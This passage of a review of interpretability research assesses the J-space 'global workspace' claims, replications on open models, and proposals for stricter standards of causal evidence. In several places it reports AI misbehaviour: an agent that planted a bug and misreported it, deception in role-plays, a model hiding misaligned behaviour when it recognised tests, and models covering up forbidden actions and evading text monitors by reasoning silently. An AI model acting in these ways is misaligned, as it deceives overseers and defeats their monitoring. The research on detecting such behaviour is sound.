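The two groups of tasks also differ in format. Most of the unaffected tasks ask the model to choose an option or copy a phrase, while most of the others ask it to compose its own answer, so the ablation may have damaged the model's ability to compose answers. But the ablation reduced performance much less on maths problems that the model solved step by step in writing than on the same problems answered directly, which counts against this explanation because the written solutions were longer. The workspace account explains this result well, because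 a model that writes down its intermediate results doesn't have to hold them internally. It is harder to explain why performance held up on multiple-choice knowledge questions but not on trivia questions. Asking the same questions in both formats would show how much the format matters.

In the experiments, ablating Claude's J-space impaired its performance on several demanding tasks but not on several easier ones. This supports a narrower claim than the one in Anthropic's public summary, which states that Claude without its J-space "lost its higher-order cognitive functions".

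### Training on reflections that nobody asks for

If a model reasons silently with the same representations it uses to speak, changing what it would say about a situation should also change how it acts in it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction with a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

The researchers took 10,000 unfinished tasks and added a question to each, such as whether there were principles the model should be thinking about. Haiku 4.5 wrote the answers with the help of principles from the constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. The researchers then removed the principles and trained the model only on the answers, without training it to behave differently in the tasks. They did not ask it to reflect during testing.

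In one test, the model had to write a progress report after an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one. The other test used role-plays with a hidden instruction to mislead the user. Another language model scored the answers from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest). The researchers also ablated 176 J-lens vectors in the first test and 63 in the second. These were the vectors for words about ethics and reflection that training had made more active.

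| Model | Dishonesty about planted bugs | Deception in role-plays |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Before training, with ablation | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| After training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| After training, with ablation | 0.22 | 0.23 |

For the planted bugs, ablation undid 0.15 of the 0.18 improvement and did not affect the untrained model, so the improvement seems to depend mostly on these vectors. The role-play result is less clear because ablation also made the untrained model more deceptive. With the vectors ablated in both models, the trained model still scored 0.25 lower than the untrained one, compared with 0.33 lower without ablation. By that comparison, about three-quarters of the improvement did not depend on the vectors.

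This prediction was novel and could have failed, but it may not favour the workspace account over others. Anthropic published three invited responses to the paper as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), including one by Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internals of language models. Nanda liked the experiment but considered it "not much evidence" for the main claims, because various theories about language models could have inspired it.

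On the persona account, training a model on thoughtful ethical reflections should make an ethical character more probable, and such a character would admit to planting a bug. The ablation results are more specific, but a supporter of this account could reply that the J-space is where the model represents the character's values. Researchers could test the two accounts by attaching the same reflections to unrelated tasks. The persona account predicts a similar gain in honesty, while the workspace account predicts a smaller one because the training would no longer connect the ethical concepts with the situations that call for them.

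### Earlier findings as "partial observations"

Gurnee and colleagues also list earlier findings that they think "can be read as partial observations" of the same structure. This part of the argument accommodates results that were already known, and a list of results that fit would leave out any that don't.

The items on the list also differ in strength as evidence. One group had used the logit lens, an older method that applies the model's final step directly to earlier activations, to find the unspoken step in answering a question. The group then changed the answer by patching along the direction it had found. This experiment is almost the same as the swap of "spider" for "ant", so it supports the claim about reasoning. The weakest evidence concerns attention heads that control which part of an image a model describes. Gurnee and colleagues call the connection between these heads and the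 J-space speculative.

They also mention function vectors, which are summaries of a task. The heads that produce them lie at depths similar to those of the heads that relay J-space content. But most of the relaying heads are spread over about a quarter of the model's depth, so the similarity could easily be a coincidence. Researchers could check whether they are the same heads. If they are not, ablating one group while sparing the other, as Yin and Steinhardt did with induction heads, would show whether the two groups have the same function.

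### A set of representations or one stream

In another response, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, say they think the experiments provide strong evidence that some representations are available for both report and reasoning. But they distinguish this "privileged set" from a "privileged stream", in which shared mechanisms connect the representations. The theory's workspace is more specific still, because it also links separate specialised modules and sends the same information to all of them.

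In the paper's illustration of a mere set, some representations are available because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, and the two kinds hardly affect each other. J-lens vectors would still have something in common, because the J-lens formula selects them all for their influence on future words.

Some of Gurnee and colleagues' results suggest a stream in which concepts compete for limited room. When the model reads a list of unrelated words, the lens shows only about six of them at a time, and when a list changes from animals to colours, the animals soon disappear. But the lens can show only concepts that correspond to single tokens, so Butlin and colleagues doubt that it can measure how much the model is holding.

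Earlier contents also seem to shape later ones. While Opus 4.5 calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 at successively deeper layers.

The third result concerns attention heads that copy J-lens vectors between tokens unusually strongly and accurately. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated the top 1% of heads by this measure, the model reported a concept they had injected into its activations 9% of the time, down from 54%. Ablating random heads in the same layers did not lower the rate. Butlin and colleagues call this the right kind of evidence but inconclusive, because the heads were selected by their average scores and each might relay only a fragment of the J-space. Ablating the heads in small groups could help settle this. If ablating different groups impaired different tasks, such as arithmetic and rhyming, that would suggest separate mechanisms.

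Another experiment shows that ablating even a single word's vector can have different effects in different layers. The model read a passage that implied France without naming it, then had to name either the implied country or a different one. Ablating the "France" vector in the later workspace layers made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions. Ablating it in the earlier workspace layers had little effect when the model was asked for the implied country, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different one. A workspace with successive stages could explain this, but so could two mechanisms that use the same word's vector.

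### Whether everything follows from reportability

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel criticised the paper in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective. He argues that Gurnee and colleagues started with a measure of reportability and then found properties that naturally accompany it, because information that a model can report will tend to be available for reasoning and later layers will tend to use it. As support, he cites the paper's statement that the logit lens, an even more direct measure of reportability, captures much of the same structure.

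Hoel's objection is mainly about theories of consciousness, but it also applies to the claim about mechanism. If the other four properties follow from the first, testing for them added little evidence for that claim.

Butlin and colleagues think the finding is far from trivial, because J-lens vectors could not be assumed to have all these effects. The experiments support this view. Swapping the language in the J-space changed the model's answer when it named the language of a Spanish passage, but not its continuation of the passage in Spanish, even though both tasks produce words. Gurnee and colleagues also compared the J-lens with the tuned lens, which researchers train to predict the model's final output from its earlier activations. The tuned lens was the best at predicting the next word and the worst at finding unspoken steps, and the J-lens showed the opposite pattern. The results on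 reasoning therefore don't come simply from choosing activations that are close to the output.

Hoel's objection still has some force, because a simpler theory predicts part of the result. In Nanda's example, a model reads the name "Michael Jordan" and retrieves "basketball" before it is clear how that fact will be needed. Many later computations may use the fact, including one that outputs the word, so an efficient model would represent it in a consistent way that all of them can read. This argument predicts, without appeal to neuroscience, that report and reasoning will share representations. It gives less reason to expect a distinct band of workspace layers, limited capacity, or an all-or-nothing transition into the workspace, so evidence on those points better distinguishes a workspace from ordinary reuse.

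### Where the workspace begins and ends

Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100 by depth. They divide Sonnet 4.5 into "sensory" layers up to about 38, workspace layers from there to about 92, and final "motor" layers that prepare the next word. They base this division partly on how similarly the J-lens vectors are arranged in different layers. By this measure, the layers form three distinct blocks.

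Hoel considers the sharp blocks one of the few results not built into the method, and cites someone else's early analysis of open models, which found no such blocks. Hoel does not rely heavily on that analysis, which is not an exact replication. Gurnee and colleagues had already acknowledged that the transition is more gradual in some models, and that examining only 25 layers makes it look sharper than it is.

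They also call their choice of later boundary "somewhat post-hoc", and have no principled way to tell a workspace representation from one about to become output. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) may help. It treats the J-lens as a mix of two kinds of readout, one of imminent output and one of a few concepts, and tries to separate them by leaving out each activation's effect on the output at its own position.

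The earlier boundary has better support, partly because of the third response, by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of the theory. They pointed out that the paper's first draft had not demonstrated ignition, the sudden, self-amplifying burst of activity that occurs in people when a stimulus crosses the threshold of awareness. The same stimulus presented exactly at the threshold triggers ignition only some of the time. Dehaene and Naccache suggested presenting a model with stimuli of graded strength and looking for the same pattern.

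Gurnee and colleagues then mixed the embeddings of two countries in varying proportions and inserted the mixture into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", using 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. In early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the mixture. From about layer 38, they stayed close to those for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. Even with the most ambiguous mixtures, most sentences produced a clear preference for one country. The main measurement did not use the J-lens, so it is independent evidence that something changes at this depth.

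A sharp switch is weaker evidence for a workspace than it first appears, because one could have predicted it without the theory. Other researchers had already found sharp boundaries in the middle layers of language models when they blended inputs. The switch also appears in the model's activations as a whole, although it becomes sharp somewhat sooner in the J-space. In the new results, the model does moderately worse at arithmetic while holding a concept in mind. Dehaene and Naccache welcomed the results but consider it unclear whether the model's limits resemble those of people.

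Another proposed experiment is based on conditioning, in which people and animals need conscious access to link two stimuli separated by a gap. In Claude's version, the first word of a sequence determines the last, with a varying number of unrelated words in between. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space impaired Claude's prediction of the last word when the gap was long but not when the two words were adjacent. Predicting across a longer gap may simply be harder, so the experiment needs an equally difficult comparison task that is automatic according to the theory.

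### Replications on open models

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. They built their lens from 25 prompts instead of 1,000. This should make little difference, because Gurnee and colleagues found that as few as ten prompts worked nearly as well.

| Experiment | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the concept that the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
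| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Finding and swapping unspoken steps in other languages | Replicated |
| Questions with an unspoken factual step | Some effect, but swapping the answer worked better |
| Planning a rhyme | Failed |
| Steps in arithmetic | Failed |
| Three blocks of layers | Four or five overlapping bands, less distinct |

Nanda regards the core claims as replicated and is convinced that models store intermediate results in something like a working memory. The failures might reflect mistakes in the replication or a less capable model. But the results are weakest for silent reasoning, which is needed to support the claim that one mechanism explains more than reports. In Claude, the timing of the swaps ruled out the possibility that the vector for an unspoken step simply contains the answer, but in Qwen this remains possible. Nanda suspects that the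 questions were too easy and included pairs such as France and Paris, whose representations may be closely related. Harder questions that Qwen can still answer would test this explanation.

The same group also found that after ambiguous text such as puns and lines of verse, the lens often showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean". Steering Qwen against these tokens made it less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme, although ablating them had little effect. The result is preliminary, but it shows that the lens can lead to new hypotheses as well as produce results that fit old ones.

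*A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) provides further support from another open model, Gemma-3-27B-IT. It examines how the model tracks which concept fills which role, such as who did something and to whom. Ablating the ten strongest J-lens vectors impaired this ability by 0.28 to 0.33 on the study's measure, and nearly all of the impairment was specific to matching concepts with roles. The result held for three versions of the lens, so it doesn't depend on the details of one version, but the versions are too closely related to count as independent tests.

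A result from Llama-3.1-8B counts against the workspace explanation, because the activity that mattered in the task was outside the J-space. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) used an arithmetic task in which the prompt shows the model a value that it may or may not adopt, and swapped parts of the activations between runs in which the model adopted the value and runs in which it did not. Swapping everything outside the J-space reduced acceptance of the value to zero, as did swapping the complete activations. Swapping only the J-space component left acceptance at 0.45–0.47, whether the swap used five J-lens vectors or 200.

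### Which tasks should need the J-space

Defenders of the workspace account could reply that Llama-3.1-8B is a small model, or that J-lens vectors represent numbers poorly, as they seemed to in Claude. They could also say that accepting a displayed value is an automatic process, which they would not expect to use the J-space. Any of these replies might be right, but the last could excuse almost any failure. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that independence from the J-space could define "automatic" in a language model. Under that definition, no experiment could find an automatic task that needs the J-space or a flexible task that doesn't.

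The paper lists as a limitation that there is "no way of predicting in advance" whether an arbitrary computation will use the J-space. Its experiments used tasks for which the distinction between automatic processing and processing that needs the J-space seemed clear. Its tentative criterion is that a model uses the J-space when it has to pass an intermediate result to whichever process the context calls for. To test this criterion, researchers could ask people who have not seen any ablation results to apply it to 50 new tasks, half of them expected to need the J-space. They would match the two halves for difficulty and answer format, publish the classification, and only then ablate the J-space in several models. If performance fell as much on the tasks classified as automatic as on the others, the account would have failed the test, and its supporters could not explain away the result by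 reclassifying the tasks.

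## Proposed standards of evidence, and the case for looser ones

Each research group decides for itself whether to publish its predictions before running an ablation, and whether to run most of the other tests described so far. Since 2020 several researchers have proposed standards that would make such tests routine. Others think the field has spent too long seeking complete explanations and should judge its work by whether it is useful.

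### Claims that an experiment could refute

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) made an early proposal in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, which criticised two popular kinds of method. Saliency methods highlight the parts of an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, that most affect a network's output. Single-neuron methods try to work out what an individual neuron responds to. Leavitt and Morcos argued that relying on the intuitions these methods give people had sometimes created an illusion of progress. They wanted researchers to turn such intuitions into hypotheses clear enough for an experiment to refute.

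This standard would rule out an explanation that only redescribes the behaviour, such as "the model gives way because it is deferential". The deference group could meet it by predicting that ablating its direction will at least halve how often the model gives way and change the model's arithmetic score by less than five points. But a falsifiable claim can pass its first test and still be wrong, as happened with Ramachandran's prediction about the mu wave.

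Lee and colleagues keep this requirement and add that claims should be reproducible and predictive. They say a developer repairing a known fault needs a refutable claim about its cause, an auditor looking for bad reasoning behind good answers needs a method that finds the same mechanism every time, and anyone hoping to anticipate failures needs predictions. Checking for reproducibility would catch a feature that exists only in one kind of data. In a case they cite, researchers identified a feature for refusing requests in a model's activations on chat text, but it did not carry over to the same model's activations on ordinary web text.

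Lee and colleagues also rate four families of methods, and none meets all three requirements. Probes do best, with "yes" for reproducibility and "maybe" for the other two, while attention maps fail all three. These ratings are of limited help in judging a particular paper, because using probes doesn't guarantee that a group fixed its predictions in advance or repeated the work on new data.

### Stating what a causal claim assumes

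Some interpretability researchers would like to borrow a convention from economics. An economist who claims that a training course raised wages has to explain why the people who took it are comparable with those who didn't. The comparison fails if ambitious people were more likely to take the course and would have earned more anyway. Comparability is an example of what economists call an identification assumption, a condition that must hold for a causal conclusion to follow from the data.

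Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, point out that interpretability methods need such assumptions too. Someone who patches activations assumes that the patch doesn't open a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Someone who attributes behaviour to an autoencoder's features assumes that these features are the model's own units rather than one of many possible ways to divide up its activations. Lin and Liu cite an experiment by Patrick Leask and colleagues that casts doubt on the second assumption. About a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same model.

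Under the proposed standards, authors should state in the abstract whether their claim is causal, and name the strategy that supports it. They should list their assumptions in a numbered section. They should test each main assumption, show how the conclusions would change if it were false, or say what finding would count against it. Finally, they should discuss what would remain of the paper if its main assumptions failed.

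The deference group's list might include the assumption that ablation leaves the model in a state it could reach by itself. If that proved false, the group would have to weaken its claim from "the model uses this direction" to "we can change the behaviour with this direction". Joshi and colleagues, who audited the wording of interpretability papers, wanted authors to fit their claims to their methods. Lin and Liu would let authors keep a strong claim as long as readers can see what it depends on.

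Their main concern is a habit they call validation metric substitution. A group reports that its patch changed the answer, or that its explanation scored well on some measure, and treats that result as proof of the causal claim. The result shows that something changed, but it establishes that the proposed mechanism was responsible only if the group's assumptions are also true.

Lin and Liu audited ten papers they selected by hand. None had a section on its assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five treated a score as causal support without separating it from the assumptions, and three more did so in part. The other two were critiques of existing methods, including Makelov and colleagues' paper on misleading patches. In a second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers. They found no sections on assumptions, and they found validation metric substitution in 19 or 26 papers,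 depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements.

The second audit is weaker than its count of zero suggests, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. An abstract rarely reveals whether the paper has a section on assumptions, so a count of zero was almost inevitable. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed any assumptions, with agreement of 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The first audit covered the main text, but only one person coded it. Together, the audits show that prominent papers leave assumptions unstated, but not how common this is across the field.

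Lin and Liu accept that authors might fill the new section with stock phrases, and want reviewers to look for real tests. Even if reviewers do this well, a disclosure rule can reveal only the assumptions that a group overlooked or kept to itself, so a false assumption can still survive if the group states it openly and nobody tests it.

### A control for each kind of evidence

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) specifies the comparison that a causal claim has to survive and works through one example. When a language model explains an answer it has already given, the explanation may draw on whatever caused the answer, or the model may invent a plausible reason. To give the answers a known cause, Eftekharizadeh began each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions with a sentence reporting that an expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. In three models with about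 2 to 8 billion parameters, this sentence made the models choose the wrong option 64–68 percentage points more often. Yet at most 6.4% of a model's explanations attributed the answer to the expert.

The models might still have used the expert's opinion internally while producing the explanation. Eftekharizadeh looked for three kinds of evidence that they did, and paired each with a control designed to give the same result if the expert's choice of option had no effect.

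| Evidence | Favourable result | Control | Result of the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few components carry the effect | They carried 2.42 times as much as random components | The same comparison on separate questions, with a required ratio of 2 | 1.85 |
| Patching activity from the answer into the explanation | It moved the model's next-word probabilities by 0.194 | Activity from a run in which the expert chose another option | 0.189 |
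| Ablating a direction that tracks the expert's choice (Llama-3.2-3B) | It had an effect of 0.0028 | Directions fitted in the same way to scrambled labels | 61–76% of the effect |

The second row shows why a control has to remove the variable itself. Patching clearly changed the explanation, but the effect barely depended on which option the expert had chosen in the run that supplied the activity. Nearly all of the effect came from inserting foreign activity of any kind.

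In the last row, the effects are fractions of the change that a different expert opinion would cause. Eftekharizadeh required the control to reproduce less than half of the direction's effect, with 95% confidence:

R = |effect of the control direction| / |effect of the real direction| < 0.5

The direction in Llama-3.2-3B tracked the expert's choice very accurately, and ablating it did more than ablating random directions that matched the overall statistics of the model's activations. A paper that used only random directions as controls could have reported success, but the control with scrambled labels showed that most of the effect came from the fitting procedure. If ablating the deference direction lowered the rate of giving way by 10 points, and ablating a direction fitted to scrambled labels lowered it by 7, R would be 0.7 and the group's claim would fail too.

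Eftekharizadeh fixed the rules before examining the test data, as McCann did with numerical thresholds. This mattered for a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, which was added to the study. In the preliminary data, ablation had a positive effect in this model that was unlikely to be chance, but the effect disappeared in the test data. A different intervention, which replaced the activity along the direction instead of removing it, passed. However, it changed the model's activations about three times as much as the same intervention along the scrambled directions, and about 12 times as much as along the random ones, so the size of the change could explain the result. Eftekharizadeh reports this problem along with the pass. Checking the size of the changes is useful because directions of the same length can still produce changes of different sizes, and other groups can easily copy the check.

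The example is weak because the largest ablation effect was only 0.28% of what a different expert opinion would cause, which left little to detect. One likely reason is that the intervention altered the activations at a single token, while the expert's sentence remained in the prompt. Eftekharizadeh therefore concludes only that the evidence does not establish that the explanations use the expert's opinion, not that they ignore it. To learn how often this standard would reject a true claim, researchers would have to apply it to a variable they already know the model uses.

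### How much unification should count against accuracy

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi ask which of several acceptable explanations researchers should prefer. They first require an acceptable explanation to be refutable, describe a causal chain, and refer to real things inside the model. They call an explanation faithful only if its steps match the model's own steps. An explanation that predicts the right outputs by different steps may be, in their phrase, a "just-so story."

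In a companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, collect the virtues that several schools of philosophy have praised in explanations, and give formulas for many of them. Accuracy is the probability of the known findings if the explanation is true. For two findings, its logarithm splits into two parts:

log P(e₁ and e₂ | h) = [ log P(e₁|h) + log P(e₂|h) ] + log [ P(e₁ and e₂ | h) / ( P(e₁|h) P(e₂|h) ) ]

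The first bracket measures how well the explanation *h* predicts each finding separately. The last term measures what *h* gains by connecting the findings, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call co-explanation. This term also appears in Myrvold's formula. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "unification" only for the term's average over the findings that might have turned up.

On this definition, accuracy already includes the credit for connecting the known findings, so adding that credit again would count it twice. In the earlier example of a shared mechanism that is strong in half of all models, each finding had a probability of 0.5 and both together had a probability of 0.41. In bits, the separate predictions score −2 and the connection adds 0.71, for a total of −1.29. A rival explanation with two unrelated causes, each producing its finding in 90% of models, gets no credit for connecting the findings,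 but it gives the pair a probability of 0.81, or −0.30 bits. The rival is therefore more accurate, and observing both findings in a single model favours it by a factor of about two.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi do discuss a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, but they don't specify how to weigh one against the other. They give most weight to simplicity, success with new data, and being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if nobody can easily adjust it to fit a contradictory result. This test would catch researchers who rename the deference direction "politeness" when an experiment goes badly. Their formula for being hard to vary subtracts an explanation's complexity from its accuracy. But they acknowledge that interpretability has no agreed measure of simplicity, so for now two groups could apply the formula to the same explanation and disagree.

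They still want more unifying explanations, because most circuits research studies one task at a time and doesn't value explanations that cover related tasks with shared parts. They give the induction head as an example of a mechanism that many tasks reuse. Later ablations by Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads matter less for few-shot learning than earlier work had suggested, which shows why a broad explanation also needs the other virtues.

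They find compact proofs the most promising method. Researchers turn an explanation into a mathematical proof that the model's performance can't fall below some level. An explanation that captures what matters allows a shorter proof or a higher guaranteed level than one that leaves out something important. Nobody yet knows how to do this usefully for much larger models.

### The case for looser standards

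A group that followed all these proposals would need months to defend one claim, and might abandon a true claim because the first measurements were noisy. The dopamine theory helped neuroscientists design the experiments that supplied causal evidence for it. If journals had required that evidence before publishing the theory, neuroscientists might have waited another 16 years to read about it.

How strict a test should be depends on how the hypotheses that pass it will be used. Suppose that ten of 100 hypotheses are true. A strict test that accepts half of the true ones and 1% of the false ones will pass five true hypotheses and about one false one. A loose test that accepts 90% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones will pass nine true hypotheses and 18 false ones. If accepting a hypothesis only means studying it for another two weeks, the loose test keeps four more true hypotheses but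 wastes about 34 more weeks on false ones, which may be worthwhile. If a developer will use the hypothesis to decide whether a model is safe, the loose test is dangerous because two-thirds of the hypotheses it accepts are false.

The best-known argument for a different approach is *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which announced that Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had largely given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team would instead work directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, and measure progress with "proxy tasks", objective tests that stand in for the real goal.

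Their leading example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with being tested, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. The team had built the most effective direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years developing, did no better. Anthropic learned something important about its model even though nobody had a full account of how the model recognised a test.

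Nanda and colleagues also describe spending much of 2024 improving how accurately autoencoders reconstruct activations, without learning whether this made the autoencoders more useful. They learned more from testing a prediction that could fail. If autoencoder features are good units, a probe built from a few of them should handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but for the most part it didn't.

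Under the pragmatic position, an explanation can be incomplete but must be strictly tested. Nanda and colleagues recommend exploring freely for a fixed period, ideally two weeks for their own work, and then finding a proxy task to check the insight. For a project that aims at understanding, the task can be a prediction that could turn out false. They also warn that a proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions would do well on a test full of admissions but miss strategic deception.

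Some readers wanted even more freedom. A commenter on the Alignment Forum objected that scientists can rarely say in advance how the most important discoveries will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin. This is a good argument for funding research with no obvious use, but researchers should still test their claims, since Newton and Darwin both offered a great deal of evidence for theirs.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction as Nanda's. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team once aimed mainly at a full understanding of neural networks, and now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down. Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models did, so people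 who monitor only its text may miss more. Another reason is that Claude and other AI models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and developers need to find out why. If a partly understood tool could catch the next cover-up, waiting for a complete theory could let it go undetected.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of this kind. One copy of a language model learns to turn an activation into a written description, and another learns to reconstruct the activation from the description. Nothing in the training directly rewards descriptions for being true, but auditors examining Claude Opus 4.6 before its release used them to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The auditors then checked these cases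 with independent methods.

That last step limits the argument for looser standards. An auditor can use an unreliable description as a lead, because a false lead wastes only the time needed to check it. But an investigation into why a model misbehaved ends in a causal claim, and a developer may retrain the model because of that claim. The same limit applies to the Sonnet 4.5 example. The experiment showed that subtracting the direction brought out misaligned behaviour. To show that the model had been hiding that behaviour because it recognised the tests, researchers also have to rule out side effects of the subtraction, which Nanda and colleagues call a core difficulty.

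Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, offer a way to reconcile the two sides by pointing out that different aims call for different explanations. If a developer only wants the chat model to stop giving way, it is enough to know that subtracting the deference direction works and does little harm elsewhere. If the developer hopes that this will also fix the flattery, the two behaviours must share a cause. Someone comparing language models with people may care most about whether the mechanism resembles human deference, which the developer doesn't need to know for either aim.

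Researchers can also publish early results without overstating them. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) introduced a refined version of the Jacobian lens in *Circuits Updates*, with a note above the post inviting readers to treat it like a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting. Labels like this let other groups use an idea long before it could meet Eftekharizadeh's standard.

### A scale of wording

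If authors choose their words to fit their evidence, readers can tell an early idea from an established mechanism. The scale below combines these proposals with the controls discussed earlier, and no single proposal contains all of it. Each step assumes that the authors have met the ones above it.

| Wording | Minimum evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "is consistent with" the findings | The explanation fits them, and the authors say which ones they used to build it | Whether the mechanism exists |
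| "is active in" these situations | Readings on new prompts that beat scrambled labels and random networks | Whether the model uses what the readings detect |
| "can change" the behaviour | An intervention that does more than equally large changes along control directions, with little general damage | Whether the mechanism operates in ordinary use |
| "contributes to" the behaviour | Ablation weakens it, and the authors state their assumptions and test the main ones, including that no unused route explains the effect | How large the contribution is |
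| "is the main cause of" the behaviour | Most of the effect disappears on ablation, and rival explanations do worse | Whether other behaviours have the same cause |
| "is a common cause of" several behaviours | It contributes to each, its activity in one predicts another, and the behaviours don't separate at later layers | How much of each behaviour it explains |
| "is the main common cause of" them | It accounts for most of each, and predictions fixed in advance succeed for new behaviours | Whether the result holds in other models |

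Even the last wording doesn't mean the explanation is unique, since Méloux and colleagues found many explanations that passed the same tests in small networks.

In the made-up example where ablation had a selective effect, removing the direction eliminated 80% of the giving way, 42% of the overpraising and 5% of the dropped hedges. With the right controls, the deference group could write that its direction is the main cause of giving way and contributes to overpraising. But more than half of the overpraising survived, so the group couldn't call the direction the main common cause of even these two behaviors unless it showed that other parts of the model had compensated for the ablation.
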